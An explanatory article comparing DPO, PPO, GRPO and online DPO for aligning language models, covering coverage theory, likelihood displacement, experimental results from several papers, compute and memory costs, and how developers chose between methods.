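Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed a very small case of this. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

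$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, whatever the value of a. A policy that always gives y₁ has zero loss, but so does one that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ the other 90%. RLHF can't produce the 10/90 policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can produce are only some of those that minimise the DPO loss. This conclusion depends on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability. Real language models give every response a positive probability, and the derivation of DPO assumes that they do. Suppose instead that the reference model gives y₃ 1% of the time and the other two 49.5% each. The DPO loss of the 10/90 policy is still zero, but RLHF can now reach that policy too. With β = 0.1, it does so if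 the reward model scores y₃ 0.61 higher than y₁. The single comparison doesn't include y₃, so the reward model can give it this score without increasing its training loss. Setting aside probabilities of exactly zero, every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the data equally well.

So the difference is one of degree. If the reward model scores y₃ the same as y₁, the RLHF policy produces y₃ about 2% of the time. If y₃ has a reference probability of one in a million, the reward model has to overrate it by about 1.5, rather than 0.61, for RLHF to arrive at the 10/90 policy. That policy has zero DPO loss in all of these cases.

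A loss of zero doesn't mean that DPO training would find the bad policy. If each response had its own score, gradient descent on this pair would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave that of y₃ unchanged, and y₃ would become slightly less likely. But in a neural network the responses share weights, so training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. Xu and colleagues tested this by training small networks on eight prompts and eight possible responses, with preference pairs that left some responses out. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept them unlikely because the KL penalty applied to whatever the policy sampled.

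They saw signs of the same problem in Llama 2 7B, trained on a dataset of safety preferences. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. That step also teaches safety directly, so this isn't a clean test of distribution shift. Four rounds of iterative DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% and gave much more helpful answers.

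### What the data have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much of the response space the data must cover for each method to have a guarantee. They assume that the reference model wrote the stored responses. The reference model covers a policy π with constant C if

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

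*Global coverage* requires a single C that works for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference model's least likely response. C must therefore be at least one divided by that response's probability. *Local coverage* requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that each method falls short of the best policy by at most order C√ε, where C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for RLHF. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's. In practice the global constant is enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 50-token response a probability of 1%, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the global constant is at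 least 10¹⁰⁰.

They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose that, in the example with three responses, the reference model gives y₃ zero probability and DPO's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, y₁ and y₂ each get e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90.5%, of the probability they should have. Probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. If the rewards are too low by 0.1, y₃ gets 63%. The difference between the two implicit rewards is still correct, so the error doesn't change the DPO loss. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so its value under the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

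RLHF avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores always lie within fixed limits, say −R and R. The reference model has no KL penalty, and moving away from it can gain at most 2R in reward, so the best policy's penalty is at most 2R and its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Without such limits, an infinite score for y₃ would make RLHF fail in the same way. Song and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. They also concede that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make a few responses vastly more likely, so the local constant isn't always small.

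The argument works only if training measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, and stored responses can't replace them. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ once in a million responses, while the policy gives it 9.5% of the time and scales down the probabilities of all other responses proportionally. Averaged over the reference model's responses, log(π_ref/π) is 0.1, so the policy seems to have hardly changed. Averaged over the policy's own responses, log(π/π_ref) is about 1.0. The difference comes from y₃, which a stored dataset would contain about once per million responses.

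Song and colleagues tested this part of the explanation separately with a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised forum posts, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Fresh samples therefore help even when used only to measure how far the policy has drifted. But in earlier work with a similar set-up, PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO did here, so drift probably isn't the whole problem.

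### When the preferred response becomes less likely too

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, as long as the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

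"Unintentional Unalignment" showed that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

DPO can make a preferred response less likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The model multiplies its internal state by a vector for each token. If "No" is preferred to "Never", a DPO step moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". In a simplified example, the vectors have only one dimension, for how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so the step makes the state less negative. That raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. The loss improves because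 the score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never". If the model began with "Yes" at 10%, "No" at 85% and "Never" at 5%, a step twice as large would leave "Yes" at 86% and "No" at 13%.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that displacement is worse when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike. This can undo safety training. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

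Displacement can also be useful when both stored responses are poor, because a good policy should give both less often. Song and colleagues show that DPO can then shift probability to a better response that isn't in the data, if the model's features relate that response to the stored ones in the right way.

Displacement doesn't always occur. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, saw the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on a different dataset, the preferred responses became more likely. They attribute this to the larger model and to clearer contrasts in the data, where a GPT-4 answer might be paired with one from GPT-3.5. The explanation based on clearer contrasts fits Razin and colleagues' account,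 which links displacement to similarity between the two responses.

Sampling from the current policy should limit the damage when a single update displaces probability, though it doesn't prevent the displacement. Once the policy starts answering "Yes", that answer appears in new pairs, and a competent judge will mark it down. Offline DPO gets this correction only if the stored data include the answer.

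### Early experiments with online training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios instead of an ever larger one. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled four public datasets. The team trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge new pairs of responses sampled from the policy. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally performed better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

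The team then tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more responses. They trained an offline policy on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order. Despite having the same data as the online policy, it did little better than the earlier offline policy on most datasets. It came close to the online policy only on a dataset of chatbot conversations. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data don't have to be perfectly on-policy.

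Offline training also produced only a slight improvement when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, even though that policy was far better than the starting one. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between responses it might give at that point in training. Song and colleagues' coverage theorem doesn't capture this, because it concerns the policies that could fit the data and not the order in which training uses the examples.

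It is less clear how far this extends to current models, because Tang and colleagues' main experiments used policies with 770 million parameters. At 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between the shuffled data and online training narrowed on two of the three datasets. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training also narrowed, but more slowly. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response, the shuffled data did about as well as online training.

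Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples matter, using tasks where the true reward depended only on response length. When the best response was as short as possible, which the reference model rarely produced, sampling more often from the current policy gave faster and better results. When the best length was close to the dataset average, sampling more often made almost no difference. The advantage was larger when they also skewed the preference data so that it no longer resembled the reference model's output.

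Tajwar and colleagues also found that online DPO with a learned reward model beat both offline DPO and PPO on the tasks where short responses were best. On the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally. They don't claim that online DPO would always beat PPO, and a reward based only on length is very different from human preference. But the result was early evidence that much of RLHF's advantage might not depend on its reinforcement learning algorithm.

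### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this on a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied how often the copy of the model that generates responses received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses, while "semi-online" DPO updated the copy every 5, 10 or 100 training steps and fully online DPO updated it after every step. They also ran GRPO fully online.

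They trained on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on everyday requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. For the everyday requests, DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. The first three columns of the table show accuracy on maths tests. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates judged by GPT-4. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark of difficult requests, judged here by GPT-4o.

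| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
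| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO matched or beat GRPO on three of the five tests. It closed about 85% of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO on AMC23 and about 76% on Arena-Hard. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of around 5 points, so the remaining gap there is little evidence that GRPO is better. GRPO's lead over online DPO on Arena-Hard is probably real, but so is online DPO's larger lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval.

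The offline policies also trained on pairs labelled by the reward model or the checker, so those labels can't explain the gap between offline and online training. The gap came from sampling from a recent version of the policy, which didn't have to be the latest. On maths, updating the generating copy every 100 steps was enough. On everyday requests, that interval made training unstable, perhaps because the 1,000 training prompts lasted only 32 steps. The preferred responses didn't become much less likely during the online and semi-online maths runs, so displacement was at most mild there.

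These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one reward model, which tended to favour long answers. They also may not hold for harder tasks, since Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed much better than iterative DPO on competitive programming.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why repeated sampling helps. The first batch of comparisons has to be large enough to show roughly what a good policy looks like. The updated policy then gives good responses more often, so the next batch contains more comparisons relevant to the final policy. This repeats with each round.

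In their simplified setting, let R be the maximum distance between the starting policy and the target, δ the error a developer will accept, and C a coverage constant. In the worst case, an offline method needs on the order of C/δ² comparisons. Online DPO needs the larger of R²/δ² and C log(R/δ). With R = 10, C = 20,000 and δ = 0.1, that is about 2 million comparisons offline and 92,000 online, ignoring constants.

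However, in this analysis the online learner gets correct labels for every new batch, which an offline learner never gets. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why online training wins when both methods start from the same human labels. If a reward model supplies the new labels, Kim and colleagues' theory shows that the online learner moves quickly towards that model's preferences, whether or not they are correct.

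In their experiments a reward model did supply the labels. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of online DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. Three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset reached 41.3%. The final gap of 4.1 points is much smaller than the one Lanchantin and colleagues found, and after its first round the online policy was still behind the policy trained on the fixed dataset. The team didn't include PPO or GRPO.

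They warn against the common shortcut of replacing the reference model with the latest policy after each round of iterative training. Each replacement lets the policy move further from the original reference model, so K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the earlier two-response example, where β was 0.5 and one round gave the better response 88% of the time, three rounds would give it 99.8% of the time. REBEL, another online method that resets its reference this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round of Kim and colleagues' tests and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. But when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed on maths tasks, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses, so neither choice is safe for every task.

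### Who labels the new pairs

Online DPO usually still needs a reward model to label its pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that online DPO removes the need for PPO's value function but not for the reward model. A developer who chose DPO to avoid training a reward model would therefore lose that benefit by switching to the online version.

Another language model can judge the new pairs instead. Guo and colleagues proposed this in 2024, calling it online AI feedback, and used Google's PaLM 2 models. Kim and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with open models and a reward model as the judge. They found that online DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass over the data. People could label the new pairs too, but human feedback is slow and expensive, which is why most preference datasets are fixed.

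Online DPO removes distribution shift from the policy's training data but not from the reward model that scores its responses, so the "no distribution shift" advantage listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is only partly true. A reward model learns from older responses, and Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from those responses. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on everyday requests, using only the reward model to score responses, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. PPO and GRPO can have the same problem when they use the same reward model. Switching between them and online DPO won't fix a poor reward model, but new human labels on the policy's latest responses might.

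## What direct comparisons found, and what each method costs

The first published comparison of the two methods favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. The classifier labelled the preference pairs and could score any new review, so the team could plot each policy's true reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence. PPO earned less even when it trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

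A weak reward model therefore can't fully explain PPO's poor results. The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem under the true reward earns at least as much of that reward as any other policy with the same KL divergence. PPO was meant to find this solution and didn't, so the optimisation failed.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO's updates were too noisy. Some prompts lead to high rewards almost whatever the response (a review that opens with praise is easy to continue positively), so PPO needs an estimate of each prompt's expected reward to distinguish a good response from an easy prompt. A value function provides this estimate, but it can be hard to train. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. GRPO, which appeared a year later, gets a similar benefit from its group averages. The sentiment result is therefore evidence against PPO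 as people ran it in 2023, and may not apply to GRPO.

The same paper's tests on human preferences were closer. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. For dialogue, the team tried a publicly available PPO model as a baseline, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as that or better.

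### PPO with better tuning

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had done badly in academic tests because researchers hadn't tuned it well. They recommend normalising the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each batch, using large batches (512 responses by default), and slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights.

The table shows the results as they added these changes one at a time. The APPS columns give the percentage of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved in at least one of five attempts. The dialogue column gives the average score of a Llama 2 7B model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), according to a reward model not used in training.

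| PPO set-up | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | HH-RLHF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Batch of 64, none of the changes | 18.0 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + large batch | 42.3 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

With a batch size of 64 and no other changes, PPO made the model much worse at programming than before training. Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest improvement, but in their results on introductory problems, normalisation added 20 points and the larger batch added 4. The moving reference model also changes the problem PPO solves, because it lets the policy drift further from its starting point than a fixed reference would.

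The changes made little difference on dialogue. PPO scored 0.706 without any of them, while DPO scored 0.611, so this tuning doesn't explain PPO's lead there. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and fully tuned PPO.

GPT-4 also compared responses from these models to 100 prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. PPO won 42 comparisons against DPO, lost 30 and tied 28. Against iterative DPO it won 36, lost 28 and tied 36. With samples this small, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five even if PPO and DPO were equally good. Human raters gave similar results, preferring PPO to DPO by 45% to 29% and PPO to iterative DPO by 38% to 33%, though they agreed with GPT-4 on only about 60% of comparisons.

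### Coding with a checked reward

Xu and colleagues found the widest gaps in programming, where they used test cases instead of a learned reward model. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and they used the same tests to label the pairs for iterative DPO. These experiments compare ways of training on a nearly perfect signal, but they can't show whether learning a reward from human preferences helps.

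The APPS figures below are again for introductory problems, with five attempts at each. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, checked them on the public tests, and submitted ten for the hidden tests.

| Training | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
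| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 22.4 |

PPO improved the two larger models but not the smallest, while iterative DPO made all three worse. On CodeContests, plain DPO's score fell from 15.2% to zero within one pass over the data, and the model began writing meaningless fragments of code. Training had broken down, so this result is weak evidence of how well DPO performs when it works.

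The source of the training pairs may be part of the reason. For CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the policy hadn't written. On APPS, the starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and when none was correct, which was often, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. These pairs could teach the policy to tell its own programs from other people's rather than to write correct ones. DPO was also much more sensitive than PPO to the starting model. With the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO's average APPS score was 0.24% starting from the pretrained model and 12.8% starting from one already fine-tuned on the task. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1%.

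Lanchantin and colleagues got a very different result on maths, where online DPO did about as well as GRPO with a checked reward. They skipped problems where the model's answers were all correct or all wrong, so every pair consisted of two of the model's own answers. They also updated the model that generated those answers far more often than in the coding experiment. Either difference could matter, as could the task and the model. Nobody seems to have repeated the coding experiment with fully online DPO, so it's hard to say how much of PPO's advantage on code came from its reinforcement learning algorithm.

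### The algorithm matters less than the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the choice of algorithm with other choices developers make. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

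| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | +9.5 |
| DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | +0.6 |
| Adding more maths and coding prompts, with PPO | −0.3 |

DPO scored highest, averaging 61.0, when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's ratings of responses from a range of models. It scored lowest, averaging 51.5, when trained on votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. That was well below the starting model, mainly because safety scores fell sharply. The 61.0 for UltraFeedback came from averaging GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Using GPT-4's single overall rating instead gave 60.3, a difference as large as the average gap between PPO and DPO.

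Using the same labelled pairs, PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the average difference was statistically significant. PPO's advantage was largest on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, even without examples of how to do so, which may explain some of the improvement in reasoning.

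Better reward models improved the policy surprisingly little. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower than before (61.6 against 62.2). The 70-billion-parameter reward model improved the policy, but mostly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

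PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses, and this helped on a narrow target with the right reward model. Using GSM8K's own training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on the test questions from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The same approach didn't improve general ability, as the last row of the table shows. On a model based on Llama 3 8B, adding maths and coding prompts cut PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, below where the model had started.

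Without the extra prompts, PPO scored 64.9 or 65.8 on this Llama 3 model, depending on the reward model, and DPO scored 64.1. In the text, Ivison and colleagues describe DPO as better here, which appears to be a slip. They didn't include online DPO, so it's unclear from their results whether PPO's small lead came from the reward model, fresh samples or PPO itself.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

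The newest comparisons suggest that online reinforcement learning helps most when responses must follow a strict format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with online GRPO on a narrow task, adjusting the balance of frequencies in audio through conversation. DPO-trained models failed to keep to the required output format when β was low, while GRPO-trained models kept to it every time, even with no KL penalty. But GRPO training gave a reward of −1 whenever the format was wrong, an explicit signal about formatting that the DPO pairs may have conveyed only indirectly. Also, setting β to zero removes the KL penalty in GRPO, but in standard DPO it removes the gradient, so the model learns nothing.

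Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods in about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using the same code and data for every method. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, while DPO reached 49.1%. The best offline method was supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, which reached 54.4%, 3.6 points below GRPO.

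On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same GRPO and DPO models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered mainly on tests similar to the training data, and mainly because it affected how well the model learned to present its answers in the expected form. Formatting had a large effect on these scores. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking, but 62.9% when the marking program looked for the answer anywhere in the text.

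The ranking also changed with model size. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO was slightly behind DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the weakest offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li had too little hardware to run GRPO on the two larger models, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO's advantage would have lasted. The study also didn't use any human preferences.

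Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, with five runs each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse at the size tested. Switching to another offline loss therefore doesn't look like a promising way to match online training.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on training with a learned reward model for ordinary requests. It mainly studies whether models chat better if they reason before answering, but it also compares DPO, PPO and GRPO on models trained without a reasoning stage. All three methods used the same reward model and the same roughly 7,500 prompts. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks covering chat, creative writing, instruction following and general knowledge.

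| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 3.4 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 11.9 | 21.6 | 8.3 | 33.5 |

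GRPO beat DPO by 5 to 6 points on each of the fine-tuned models. PPO usually scored in between, but it left the Qwen model without fine-tuning worse than before training. The reward model also labelled DPO's pairs, so the use of a separate reward model doesn't explain the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues call their version of DPO on-policy, but the starting model generated all the responses before training began, which makes their version offline in the sense used here. Their results therefore fit those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who closed most of a similar gap by moving DPO online.

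The settings weren't equivalent, though. PPO and GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.001, while DPO used a β of 0.1. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, but PPO and GRPO were probably held much less tightly to the starting model. This difference may explain some of GRPO's lead.

GRPO did worse than DPO on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions such as "do not use commas". The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.5 before training, 51.4 after DPO, 42.0 after PPO and 36.8 after GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, which was poor at detecting whether a response had followed such instructions. GRPO optimised more strongly for the reward model's preferences than DPO did, which raised its scores on the chat benchmarks but lowered them on IFEval.

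### Memory, time and tuning

DPO's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory and updates two of them, the policy and the value function. DPO keeps only the policy and a frozen reference model. In a common training set-up, each parameter being trained takes up 16 bytes (for its weight, gradient and optimiser state) and each frozen parameter takes up 2. If every model has 13 billion parameters, PPO-based RLHF needs 468 GB and DPO needs 234 GB, excluding the memory for processing the text itself.

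| Method | Models updated | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | policy | reference | 234 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward | 260 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward | 260 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | policy, value function | reference, reward | 468 GB |

The value function takes up most of PPO's extra memory. A smaller reward model would save little, because it's frozen. GRPO and online DPO look the same in this table, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that GRPO needs more memory at each step because it trains on a whole group of responses per prompt, while DPO trains on only two. All the online methods also need hardware to generate responses. Lanchantin's team used 32 GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model and another 8 to generate text.

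Online training is slow because it requires generating text. Ivison and colleagues report that training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 preference pairs took 9 hours with DPO. RLHF took roughly nine times as long, with around 10 hours for the reward model and then 3 days for PPO. More than 95% of PPO's time was spent generating responses.

The team cut PPO's training from 60 hours to 12 by generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64, but by the last updates on each batch the policy differed from the version that had generated the responses. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0 on that dataset. Generating four responses per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of the drop in score but took 32 hours. The team's main comparison gives 62.2 for the 60-hour set-up, so the score may vary by half a point between runs, which is nearly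 as much as PPO's average lead over DPO.

Developers can also reduce the delay by using semi-online DPO, which can generate the responses for several training steps in parallel. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, this did not reduce accuracy on maths. Specialised software for generating text has also become more common since 2024, so the difference is probably less than ninefold today.

Li's more recent measurements still show a large gap in cost. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO took about 6 times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used 10 times as much GPU time for each point of improvement on GSM8K. At 0.5 billion parameters, it cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. The absolute cost is low for models this small. All 240 or so runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, or around $705.

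Tuning takes additional compute, and papers rarely report how much. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO was sensitive to more than the settings Xu and colleagues identified. It sometimes collapsed when trained for more than one pass over the prompts, and it became unstable when they reused each batch of responses. The best KL coefficient depended on the reward model and on what they measured. As the coefficient fell, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising while maths scores dropped, so a team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen a setting that made the model worse at maths.

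DPO has fewer settings, but training with it can still be unreliable. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. Online DPO seems to need even more care. Lanchantin and colleagues report that training often diverged suddenly, and that they controlled this mainly by increasing a small constant in the optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero.

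### What developers chose

The best-known early chatbots used reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude were trained using RLHF with PPO, and Meta used PPO for the chat version of Llama 2. After DPO appeared in 2023, developers of open models quickly adopted it because it was easy to run. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 among the strong models trained with DPO.

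Meta then switched to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. It had also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval. Bhaskar and colleagues' later IFEval scores agree with this. Meta trained in several rounds, mainly on new human comparisons of responses from its latest models, so this wasn't plain offline DPO. It also used a separate reward model to select responses for supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3's training therefore included two of the three parts of RLHF and left out only the reinforcement learning algorithm.

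More recent recipes often use both approaches in sequence. For Tülu 3, released in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on maths problems and other tasks with checkable answers. Ai2 kept the same order for OLMo 3 a year later. The last stage, which isn't RLHF, adds skills that models learn poorly from preference pairs, while the preferences are learned through DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers, by contrast, used GRPO for open-ended tasks as well as checkable ones.

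A developer's choice of method is weak evidence about which one gives better results. Companies also care about cost, their existing software and how many experiments they can run before a release, and the quality of the finished model depends on its size and data at least as much as on the algorithm. For example, Ai2 researchers found in mid-2024 that PPO did slightly better than DPO on every dataset they tried, but several of them then worked on Tülu 3, which used DPO for its preference stage a few months later. That was a reasonable decision even if PPO is the better method, because PPO led by 0.7 points and took roughly nine times as long to train.

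## How reinforcement learning balances several rewards

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, A wins by 0.69 to 0.59. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.71 to 0.41. The two responses tie when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6.

An annotator who gives one overall label has to trade off objectives such as helpfulness and safety, but the label records only which response won. A policy or reward model trained on such labels learns whatever trade-off the annotators made on average. If the developer later wants a more cautious model, the labels don't help, because they don't show whether the losing response was safer. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, the developer can change the weights and rerun the reinforcement learning stage without collecting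 new data.

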